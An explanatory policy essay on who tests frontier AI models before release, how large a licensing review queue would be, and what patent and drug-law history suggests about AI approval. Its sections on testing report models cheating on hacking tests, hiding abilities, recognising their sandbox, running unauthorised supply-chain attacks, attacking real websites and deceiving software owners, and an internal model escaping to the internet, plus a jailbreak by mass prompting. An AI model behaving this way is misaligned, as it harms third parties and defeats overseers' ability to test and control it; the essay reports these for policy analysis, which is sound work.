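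By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, as NIST reported in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can see what the underlying model can do.

In April the White House removed the center's new head, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and in November the center still had no permanent leader. In June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments. It has since published a test of the Chinese model Kimi K3, done jointly with the British institute, so the ban seems to apply mainly to American models. In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters'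 *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relied on a report by The Information.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has £360 million in government funding and recruits from intelligence agencies, universities and AI companies. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), in April it was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and it released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Its researchers get no information about how companies train their models.

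The institute depends on the companies' goodwill. In September the White House asked the companies to withhold new models from the British testers until American agencies had finished their own reviews (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). Britain regained access after 17 days. On 12 October a British minister confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026).

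The European Union has the opposite problem. Its AI Office can demand documents and test models without the developer's consent, but it has had those powers only since August. When the European Commission set up the office in 2024, it planned for more than 140 staff, including lawyers and economists. The office also promotes AI research and investment, which leaves far fewer people to test models.

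| Body | Staff | Money | Legal power over developers | Testing record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US center | About 30 | About $15 million this year | None | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 |
| UK institute | About 100 | Roughly $80–90 million a year | None | Findings on Mythos six days after its announcement |
| EU AI Office | More than 140 planned, for all its work | Part of the Commission's budget | Can demand documents, test, fine and order a withdrawal | Powers began in August 2026 |

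The American center also has little influence over decisions. It seems to have tested Anthropic's model only days before the Commerce Department forced the model offline in June, and Transformer reports that the results mattered little. The developers' safety reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that the American center found. The comparison may be unfair to the American center, which also tests in classified settings and may have reported weaknesses to the companies privately.

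Government review caused two short delays in 2026 whose length outsiders can work out. OpenAI got approval for a broad launch of GPT-5.6 twelve days after the planned date, and the British testers lost 17 days. Neither number measures how long the testing took, since much of the time may have been spent waiting for a decision.

### How long would the queue be?

The average number of models under review equals the number that arrive each day multiplied by the number of days each review takes. This is Little's law, which holds for any queue that isn't growing without limit.

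Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis counted it as the company's fourth model in seven weeks. At that rate, if each review took thirty days, Google alone would have an average of about 2.4 models under review at once.

Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI released models at the same pace, and four other developers (Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, for example) released them at half that pace. Companies also update models after release, so the table adds two updates for each new model and compares a seven-day check of each update with a full review.

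| What needs a review | Arrivals in seven weeks | Under review at once |
|---|---|---|
| Google's new models | 4 | 2.4 |
| New models from three leading developers | 12 | 7.3 |
| New models from seven developers | 20 | 12.2 |
| The same, with a seven-day check of each update | 20, plus 40 updates | 18.0 |
| The same, with a full review of each update | 60 | 36.7 |
| One major model from each of the seven every six months | About 2 | 1.2 |

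These numbers are rough, because Google's seven weeks may have been an unusual burst and the paces of the other companies are assumptions. The definition of a new model matters more, since it changes the workload thirtyfold between the rows. A law that required review only for large jumps in ability would need few examiners, but it would encourage developers to split a large improvement into several small updates.

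If each review occupied five people full time, twelve reviews would need about sixty people, twice the American center's staff. Even if the center did all 40 of its evaluations in the eleven months after it took its present form in June 2025, it completed fewer than four a month, compared with about twelve new models a month in the seven-developer case. Many of those evaluations were probably narrower than a licensing review.

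If models arrive faster than examiners can review them, the backlog keeps growing. With twelve arriving each month and eight reviewed, 48 models would be waiting after a year, and the newest would wait six months. Some inventors waited that long for a patent examiner in the early 1850s, but a model might be obsolete by then.

Examiners would also need spare time. In the simplest queueing model, with one team and random arrivals, the average time from submission to decision is the review time divided by the share of time the team is free. That average is twice the review time if the team is busy half the time, and ten times the review time if it is busy nine-tenths of the time. At the busier level, a model that needs a thirty-day review would wait about three hundred days for a decision. Several teams sharing one queue would decide faster, but an agency with just enough staff for the average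 load would still fall badly behind whenever several companies released models together.

### What an examiner can test

Dangerous-capability tests measure what a model could do for someone who wanted to misuse it. The British institute built a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours, and found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could finish it much faster. Its testers also check whether safeguards hold. In one session they asked a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax, and when it refused, they sent it thousands of automated prompts until it gave them a recipe.

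A model that succeeds at such a test clearly has the ability being tested, but a failure is harder to interpret because the testers may have given the model too little computing power. AISI found that raising the usual limits changed how capable the models appeared and how hard a task they could solve. In July the institute warned that the most informative tests might be expensive, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). An agency with a long queue and a small budget would therefore be tempted to run tests that make models look safer than they are.

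Alignment tests check whether a model does harmful things without being asked. In September, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models did. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people rely on.

On 28 September, the day AISI published that result, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model was more deceptive in the company's own tests and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said it fell short of the company's standards. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

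Alignment tests can stop a release, and this one probably delayed OpenAI longer than the government's review of GPT-5.6 had. But OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and made the decision. Another company with the same results could have released the model, and no American law would have required anyone to check.

A safety case is a structured argument, written by the developer, that a model is safe for a particular use. The examiner judges whether the evidence supports each step. The easiest argument is that the model can't do the dangerous thing, and AISI published a template for it in 2024. A developer can't make that argument about hacking once its model has completed a 32-step attack. It then has to argue that its safeguards will stop misuse, or that the model won't misbehave even when it could, and tests give weaker evidence for both claims. OpenAI said in November that it had introduced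 safety cases, so examiners may soon have more to review.

### Where the tests fall short

A model may work out that it is being tested. AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and tried to keep it from learning where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and pieced together a timeline of the institute's research. OpenClaw was not trying to pass a safety test, but a model that can learn this much could behave well only until the test is over.

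In July AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its tests of hacking ability. A score can be too high if the model cheats and will be too low if the model hides its ability, so examiners also need to read the record of what the model did, which takes more time.

Testing can be dangerous too. In July the British institute gave models unrestricted internet access during a hacking exercise, and 10 of the 122 systems tested attacked real websites instead of simulated ones, according to the British newspaper Eastern Eye. One wrote malicious software, contacted software owners under invented names and tried to persuade them to install it. Another switched to Danish after learning an administrator's nationality. The newspaper reported no real-world harm, but the institute halted some of its testing and suspended work on Mythos. If an office had to approve models before launch, such an accident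 could stop every launch awaiting approval.

Nobody has agreed on a pass mark. The British institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, so a rule that allowed no gaps would have blocked them all. An examiner could instead measure how much effort an attack takes. In the spring, the institute needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. A regulator could require a minimum number of hours, but somebody would have to decide how many are enough. The testing methods are also unsettled. In the United States, NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring uplift, the extra ability that people gain from using AI.

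A test before release also comes after the developer's own staff have started using the model. Lorica (2026) notes in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* that in September an OpenAI model used only inside the company exploited a badly configured network and gained limited internet access. Lorica, a technology writer who is wary of new regulation, supports requiring companies to report serious incidents with internal models and thinks it is practical to test models before they help build their successors. But he doubts that a company's own assessment would be enough.

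Models that anyone can download raise a further problem because their users can retrain them. AISI found that removing dangerous material from the training data of biological models was an effective safeguard, though retraining might undo it. An examiner who approves such a model has tested only the version the developer released.

### Who could add reviewers, and who would pay them?

Governments could hire more people. A House bill would raise the American center's budget to $20 million, the most that House spending rules currently allow. The news site FedScoop reported that Representative Jay Obernolte offered an amendment to make it $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody could yet know what the center would need. At the current cost per employee in Britain or the United States, $100 million would pay for roughly 120 to 200 people. That would cover the sixty reviewers in the seven-developer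 case and leave spare capacity for surges.

Finding examiners would be harder. The British institute pays its staff, apart from its leaders, at most £145,000 a year, and many of them gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. The leader of its red team, the group that attacks models to find their weaknesses, is an American. The American center can't hire foreigners, because NIST requires its employees to be US citizens.

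Government reviewers have conflicts of interest as well. The American center's duties include guarding against foreign regulation of American technology and ensuring that the United States dominates international standards. If it found that an American model was dangerous and a Chinese one was not, publishing the result would hurt the interests it is supposed to protect. The more closely its staff work with the White House, the more easily politics can determine which findings are published. Some people in Washington nonetheless think the move could bring the center more money and prominence.

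Industry fees could pay for reviewers without a budget increase from Congress. Fees have paid the Patent Office's salaries since 1836. If seven developers split a budget the size of the British institute's, each would owe about $12 million a year, which is small for companies of their size. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes voluntary fees, but a company could then punish a strict reviewer by leaving the scheme. A compulsory fee, collected whether the model passes or fails, would remove most of that pressure.

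The federation would spend the fees on outside auditors. It argues that private experts should do the testing because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. A federal clearinghouse would accredit the auditors and assign them, so companies couldn't choose their own.

That provision addresses the best-known conflict of interest in auditing. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and many bad mortgage investments received top grades. Lorica cites this precedent and prefers the model of Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products against independent standards. The auditors under the White House accord are closer to the rating agencies, since each company picks and pays its own. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have required a licensed auditor, but it would not have made companies follow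 the auditor's recommendations.

Private auditors may add few reviewers at first, because they would compete with governments for the same few experts. Shared tools would help new firms start. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that Inspect, the British institute's free testing software, could become a common standard, and that Britain's national accreditation service could certify firms. They also want the institute to help those firms grow, which would give it a commercial interest in the auditors whose work it should question.

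Evaluators inside a company would see models before release, along with the company's safety procedures for them. Anthropic has already given researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, much the same access as its own employees. The SAFE AI Act would give government officials a similar position by law. Inside evaluators can start while a model is still in training, so they could finish much of the review by the planned launch date. This would shorten the delay but not reduce the work, and each large developer would need its own team of evaluators.

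Examiners may be too close to the companies they review. An evaluator who enters by invitation may hesitate to write a report that would end the invitation, and one who enters by law may still hope for a job at the company. People already move between AI companies and the groups that study or oversee them. Of those who worked on *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie study of California's law, one writer has joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer has joined the state office that receives California's incident reports. Ian Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake after joining the British institute, which he helped found. A rule could require every examiner to sell such stakes and to wait before working for a company they have reviewed, though both requirements would make hiring harder.

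AI tools could save reviewers the most time, since so much of the work is reading long records of what a model did. AISI has released software that stops a test once the result is precise enough, and a tool called Transect that helps people follow an agent's actions and check their interpretation against the record. Letting an AI model make the judgment is riskier. If the reviewer uses the developer's own model, it may miss errors it shares with the model under test, and the developer would have supplied its own examiner. Using a competitor's model would avoid that problem, but a rival's product would then help decide whether the launch goes ahead.

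## How far does the patent history apply to AI models?

The patent history is a good guide to how officials and applicants behave under each kind of rule, but not to whether AI models should need permission, because a dangerous model could kill people, whereas a bad patent cost them money. American drug law is a closer case. Congress at first let new medicines go on sale unless officials objected in time, then required approval, and thirty years later made the industry help pay for reviews because approvals took too long.

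People who argue about licensing AI usually compare it with medicines, cars, aircraft, nuclear power or banks. A brief search turned up no author who compares it with the patent laws of 1793 and 1836.

### Where the comparison holds

Review works badly when the people who decide have other jobs, as the patent board of 1790 found. The American testing center has full-time staff, but they don't decide whether a model may go on sale. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton 2026), a memo for the center-left think tank Third Way, notes that the officials who heard about the hole in the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable before the government restricted the model in June 2026 had taken no part in the earlier safety tests. Jefferson wanted to get rid of his patent work, but a White House that has gained influence over a valuable industry has less reason to hand the work to specialists.

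Officials who receive filings also tend to start judging them. Thornton turned away applicants for years without any legal power to do so. The Chinese government, and then the US government, decided when models could launch through procedures that did not formally require approval. Craig, however, made no attempt to judge inventions. Thornton's superiors sometimes overruled him. The companies that dealt with the White House in 2026 had no set way to appeal, so officials had more freedom than he did.

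When a government accepts a filing, people may trust something that nobody has checked. Patentees used the great seal to gain this kind of trust. To prevent it with drugs, the U.S. *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1938) made it a crime for a company to say on a label or in an advertisement that its application had taken effect. Congress kept the ban in the *Drug Amendments of 1962*, even though officials now had to approve each drug. China does nearly the opposite with AI. Users can see a chatbot's registration number and could easily take it as a sign that the model is safe in ways the regulator has hardly tested. A notification law for AI could copy the drug law's ban.

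Reviewers can also have interests of their own or answer to politicians. Thornton attacked Fulton's steamboat patent after investing in a rival boat, and McClelland wanted the examiners' jobs for his party's supporters. Sexton writes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had abilities similar to Fable's, yet the administration treated the two companies very differently. That doesn't prove favouritism, because a report of a hole in one model's safeguards is a reason to examine that model. But the temptation to favour one company is greater now than in Thornton's day. Thornton could help or hurt one inventor among hundreds, while an official who delays a leading AI model can change which company is ahead.

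### Where it breaks down

The Patent Office expected about 1,100 applications in 1836, many from people it would never deal with again. A reviewer of AI models would deal with the same few companies repeatedly. Five to ten firms develop frontier systems in the United States, according to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025).

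A company that will soon bring another product to the same office has a reason to be honest with it. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes this incentive in the drug industry, where the newest medicines earn the most. The man who copied an invention's model in the Patent Office and sold the rights county by county had no future application to put at risk. But patent examiners could learn from thousands of similar cases, while an AI examiner would see perhaps 150 new models a year, and lessons from one might not apply to the next.

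Patent examiners and AI examiners also answer different questions. Both can miss something, since an older version of Amos Pell's side flue might stand in a workshop that nobody searched, and a model might have a danger that no test revealed. But everyone agreed on what the patent examiner was looking for, while officials have not agreed on how much danger is acceptable in an AI model. The examiners of 1837 avoided questions of that kind by not judging whether an invention was worth having.

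A patent's written claim also stays the same unless the office reissues the patent. But a developer can retrain a released model or connect it to new tools, and so can anyone who has downloaded it. Carpenter and Ezell think it is hard to say when such a change produces a new model that needs another review.

The greatest difference between void patents and AI models is in the harm they can do. A void patent hurt people through demands for money, usually in small amounts. The courts likely left some of this harm unrepaired, because a shopkeeper who had already paid Pell ten dollars would probably not have sued to get it back. But the demands ended when the patent expired or a court declared it void. If a model helps someone make a biological weapon, a judgment against the developer can't undo the harm.

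The developer might not be able to pay either. For a company just over California's $500 million revenue threshold, the smallest financial loss that counts as a catastrophe under that state's law would equal two years of revenue. Inability to pay is one of the conditions under which Shavell found that lawsuits deter too little.

### What changes in the cost formula

The formula for patents left out delay, which did inventors little harm. For AI models it has to go in.

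The table's cost per review assumes that five people work on each model for thirty days, at the roughly $850,000 a year that the British institute spends per employee.

| Term | Patents in 1836 | Frontier models | Effect on the case for examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one review (*e*) | $12 | About $350,000 | Weakens it a little |
| Share of applications that are bad (*b*) | 40%, assumed | Unknown, probably low for catastrophic dangers | Weakens it |
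| Share of bad ones caught (*q*) | 75%, assumed | Unknown, probably lower, since a model can hide its abilities | Weakens it |
| Mistaken refusals (*r* and *v*) | 5%, at $500 each | Depends on the pass mark, and each one blocks a whole product | Weakens it |
| Delay | Small | Lost use of every safe model that waits | Weakens it a lot |
| Chance and cost of a lawsuit (*d* and *L*) | 5%, at $500 | Uncertain, but small beside the harm itself | Changes little |
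| Other harm (*h*) | $75 to $750 for each bad patent | Up to many deaths or billions of dollars, perhaps beyond repair | Strengthens it a lot |

Nearly every change weakens the case for examination, so the argument for licensing AI depends almost entirely on the size of the possible harm.

Suppose a new model would earn its developer $1 billion a year. A thirty-day wait then costs $82 million in sales, more than two hundred times the cost of the review. If all of that is a real loss and examiners never wrongly refuse a license, the reviews must prevent one $1 billion disaster for every 12 models reviewed to pay for themselves. If the disaster would cost $100 billion, preventing one for every 1,200 models is enough.

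Much of the $82 million may not be a real loss, because customers can use an older model or a rival's for a month. If only a tenth is a real loss, review breaks even if it prevents the smaller disaster in about one model in 120, or the larger in about one in 12,000. If evaluators finish during training, without delaying the launch, the only cost is the $350,000, and preventing one billion-dollar disaster in about 2,900 reviews would cover it. Shortening the delay therefore strengthens the case for review far more than making the review cheaper.

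Nobody knows how often reviewing AI models would prevent a disaster. Sexton, who supports mandatory vetting, wrote in August that the catastrophic effects were still theoretical, but that models already had abilities that could cause them, especially in hacking. In the 1830s, the harms from unexamined patents were small and frequent, and Ruggles could in principle have counted them.

### Drug law, the closer case

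A drug company needs permission to sell its product, as a licensed AI developer would, and a reviewer's mistake can kill people. Before 1938, drug companies needed no permission. Officials could act against an adulterated or mislabelled drug only after it was on sale, and the law did not directly address safety.

Congress was already working on a stronger drug law when a company sold the drug sulfanilamide dissolved in a poisonous solvent. More than a hundred people died before anyone could warn the public or remove it. Smith, who ran the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) branch that reviewed new medicines, writes in *Assuring the Safety of New Drugs* (1956) that early drafts of the law had treated an unsafe drug as a labelling offence. The deaths convinced Congress that it needed special rules for new drugs.

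Under the 1938 Act, a company had to file its safety tests, the drug's composition and its manufacturing methods. The application took effect on the sixtieth day after filing unless officials postponed it, which they could do until the 180th day. Officials could refuse the application after offering the company a hearing, and they could do so simply because they had too little information to tell whether the drug was safe. The company could appeal a refusal to a federal court.

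By January 1956 companies had filed 10,350 new drug applications, and 7,365 had taken effect. Companies had withdrawn about 500, usually because they had not shown that the drug was safe, and another 1,800 were incomplete. Smith admitted that most new drugs would probably have been safe without any government control, but he thought the procedure was justified if it prevented even rare injuries. In 1836 Ruggles had instead argued that a considerable portion of patents were void. Supporters of AI licensing need Smith's argument, because most models will probably not cause a catastrophe.

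The sixty-day rule's hardest test came in September 1960, when Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Germany. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026), a history article from Washington's public broadcaster, reports that the FDA gave the application to Kelsey, its newest reviewer, because her supervisors thought a sleeping pill would be easy to review. She was one of seven full-time and four part-time reviewers. If companies were still applying at the average rate of 1938 to 1956, each reviewer had more than fifty applications a year.

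Kelsey and two colleagues found badly translated documents, doctors' reports that read like testimonials, and no data on long-term use. She thought the company had not shown that the drug was safe, though she didn't think it was dangerous. Every sixty days she asked for more data, while the company telephoned, visited and complained to her superiors. Early in 1961 she read a report of nerve damage in long-term users and began to ask about the drug's effects in pregnancy. By November doctors in Germany had linked it to severe birth defects and European companies had stopped selling it. Richardson-Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962. Thalidomide harmed more than 2,500 babies in Germany, and investigators found 17 cases in the United States.

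Kelsey had turned a rule that favoured release into one that favoured waiting, much as Thornton had tried to do with patents, but unlike him she had a legal ground for it, in the 1938 Act. The outcome still depended on her. Another reviewer might have trusted the German experience, and if the FDA had missed the deadline, the drug would have gone on sale.

The American cases also exposed a gap in the law. The 1938 Act let companies supply unapproved drugs to experts for research. Richardson-Merrell told the FDA that it had engaged fifty doctors, but it gave 2.5 million tablets to about a thousand doctors, and more than 20,000 Americans took them. An AI licence that covered only public release would leave a similar gap, because the developer's own staff and trusted partners use a model before its release.

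Senator Estes Kefauver had been trying for years to regulate the drug industry more tightly and lower prices. *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on neglected drugs, explains that his bill had too little support until the thalidomide disaster. It then passed in October 1962, without most of its measures on prices. Like Ruggles's bill, it was already written when Congress became willing to act.

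The 1962 amendments reversed the default rule by barring companies from selling a new drug until officials approved it. A company had to show through well-controlled studies that the drug was effective as well as safe. Officials had 180 days, or longer if the company agreed, to approve the application or offer a hearing. The amendments also let officials require animal tests before any trial on people, and signed agreements from the doctors who received experimental drugs, which partly closed the gap that Richardson-Merrell had used.

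The new rule created a backlog. By 1987 the median application took 29 months, nearly five times the statutory period, according to *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review article for emergency physicians. The FDA has blamed chronic understaffing and says American patients waited longer than patients elsewhere for new AIDS drugs. The Congressional Research Service's *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act* reports that the backlog also worried Congress when it introduced fees in 1992.

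Budget officials had proposed drug review fees since the 1950s, but the FDA kept refusing them. *PDUFA Lays the Foundation*, an FDA history by Woodcock and Junod, describes its reasons. The agency argued that drug reviews benefited the public rather than the companies, and one commissioner feared that small firms would stop applying. The companies opposed fees too. Under the rules of 1959, the money would have gone to the Treasury, so the agency would have gained nothing from collecting it. The Patent Office had been in the same position before 1836.

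The 1992 law let the FDA spend the fees on reviews in return for meeting deadlines. GAO, Congress's auditing office, reported in *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times* (2002) that the staff reviewing drugs and biological products grew from about 1,300 to 2,300 by 2001. The median approval time for standard drugs fell from 27 months to 14. By then the companies were paying nearly half the cost of the reviews.

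Faster reviews may have let more unsafe drugs through. GAO found that safety problems led companies to withdraw 1.56 per cent of the drugs approved from 1993 to 1996 and 5.34 per cent of those approved from 1997 to 2000. The FDA replied that there were too few withdrawals in each period for a fair comparison. The rate rose only slightly, from 3.10 to 3.47 per cent, between the eight years before the fees began and the eight years after. The share of applications that ended in approval rose from 60 to 80 per cent during the 1990s but, as with the patent examiners of the 1850s, a higher approval rate alone doesn't show that the reviewers had become too lenient.

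Of the bills now before Congress, the revised FRONTIER Act and, apparently, the SAFE AI Act resemble the rule of 1938, while the MONITOR Act would start from the rule of 1962. A 29-month queue like the one of 1987 would do far more damage to AI than it did to medicine, because developers can release and replace several generations of models in that time.

### The argument over licensing AI

In 2023 some of the strongest support for licensing came from the industry. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for an approval system, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, telling the Senate that the company supported risk assessments before release and licensing of the kind "common in safety-critical and other high-risk contexts". Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, also told senators that "we need a licensing regime". Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed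 a framework in which a developer would keep its licence only if it maintained programs for managing risk, testing before release and reporting incidents.

Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, supported a narrower system that would license only the riskiest AI, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and lighter rules seemed inadequate. They feared that licensing the models of 2023 would burden developers too much. They also suggested a second licence for development, because someone could steal a model before its release and a release licence alone might not be enough. Their condition for licensing is closer to being met now that models can complete long attacks on a company network.

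Carpenter and Ezell, of Harvard, ask what has made approval work for medicines. They define approval as a system in which the regulator makes a company run tests and can then veto the product based on the results. Each part strengthens the other, since companies test more carefully when the regulator can refuse. But the system depends on conditions that developed over decades. Regulators know which product they are judging and who makes it. They know which harms to look for, such as liver damage, and can use large trials to estimate how often these occur. Companies can't easily hide the trials, because they involve hospitals, outside scientists and funding agencies.

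Frontier AI meets few of these conditions, in their view. Developers can test a model in private, and may not write down what they find. Testers are looking for harms that have never happened, and nobody can assign a probability to them. Banks are easier to watch, partly because government agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, while the American AI center has about thirty people. Even the FDA struggles with follow-up. Companies promised 85 further studies for drugs approved in 2008, and five years later they had completed 26.

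Some of this has improved since 2024. Government testers have examined dozens of models, including unreleased ones, and very large training runs need so much computing power that data centre owners may notice them. Unknown harms remain a problem, but the thalidomide case offers a partial answer. Kelsey had not identified the birth defects, but she could refuse approval because the company had not shown that the drug was safe. The delay gave other people time to discover the harm.

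That reply also has a weakness, because the evidence against thalidomide came from countries that were already selling it. If every country made developers wait, people would learn little from the wait beyond the test results. Releasing a model in stages, first to people defending computer networks and then to the public, would supply some evidence while exposing fewer people. Sexton wants this, and he also wants any decision to block a model to have a time limit and be as reversible as possible.

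Registration has these difficulties too. Carpenter and Ezell cite Guha and colleagues (2023) on practical weaknesses in registration and reporting rules as well as in licensing. Under any of these rules, officials must define which models are covered, find the ones that developers don't report, and obtain informative tests. Craig's patent office had a similar problem on a smaller scale, since it missed rival applications that nobody had read.

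Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large AI companies instead of individual models. They criticise rules that apply above a certain amount of training compute, because in 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that was better at mathematics and coding than many larger ones. A rule triggered by dangerous abilities would be worse, they argue, because a developer could avoid it by not looking for them. The 1793 patent oath had the same flaw, since an applicant who hadn't searched for earlier inventions could swear it more easily.

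They would instead cover any company that spends, for example, more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research. They say this differs from drug law because a pill rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but a bank can become dangerous overnight through its own mistakes, and so can an AI company. Rules about models would miss the risk that thieves steal the company's research secrets or that an employee sabotages its safety systems.

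Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach would also reduce the delay that dominates the cost formula. If inspectors approved a company's procedures, it might not have to wait for a decision on each new model. They don't propose a licence, though, and leave open how strict the rules should be. A spending threshold could also miss some dangerous models, because if small models can match large ones, a company that spends much less than $1 billion may eventually build one.

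Castro, in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026), opposes any requirement for approval before release. He was writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, in response to a White House adviser's suggestion that developers should have to prove a model safe before releasing it, as drug companies do. He thinks an AI model is more like a publication than a drug, and American law punishes harmful speech afterwards instead of requiring permission for it.

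This objection is strongest where a licence would cover what a model says, as it does in China. The Center for American Progress worries that an American administration could secretly demand changes to a model's answers before allowing its release. The objection is weaker against a test of whether a model can break into a company's network. A law could limit the licence to such tests and let a court strike down any condition about opinions.

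Castro also expects politics to decide technical questions once a company needs permission. In May he pointed out that the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic would have gone very differently if the government could easily have held up all the company's releases. In June the government did restrict Anthropic's models, although no law required approval. Sexton replies that a standing government veto "is already the status quo", so Congress can only choose whether to put rules around it. The Cato Institute dislikes approval systems as much as Castro does, but it too now wants Congress to write limits into law.

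The two sides partly agree about delay. Castro notes that the Federal Aviation Administration takes five to nine years to review the safety of new aircraft. Sexton admits that government agencies can take years to make decisions while AI companies release models every few months, and cites a sunscreen ingredient that the FDA approved in June 2026 after years of use in Europe and Asia. He would give the American testing center at least $100 million a year. The drug fees suggest that money can reduce delays, though the FDA needed most of a decade to halve its median time for standard drugs.

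Castro's objection about foreign models is harder to answer, and the patent history helps little. An American patent applied only in the United States, so it made no difference to an American examiner if another country granted patents carelessly. A model that a foreign developer puts online reaches Americans at once, and an American licensing law would bind mainly the companies that sell in the United States. Carpenter and Ezell find some reassurance in drug law, where Europe once had weaker standards and moved towards the American ones. But officials can keep an unapproved medicine out of pharmacies much more easily than they can stop people from downloading a model.

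Carpenter and Ezell would begin with lighter rules and learn from them, as the United States did with medicines between 1906 and 1962. Registration helped patent law in a similar way, by giving the examiners of 1836 four decades of specifications to search. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that if the first serious failure is catastrophic, there may be no chance to apply the lesson, and that the worst risks may call for stricter rules from the start. Congress passed the drug laws of 1938 and 1962 after people had died or suffered terrible injuries, and each time it could still act to prevent the next disaster.
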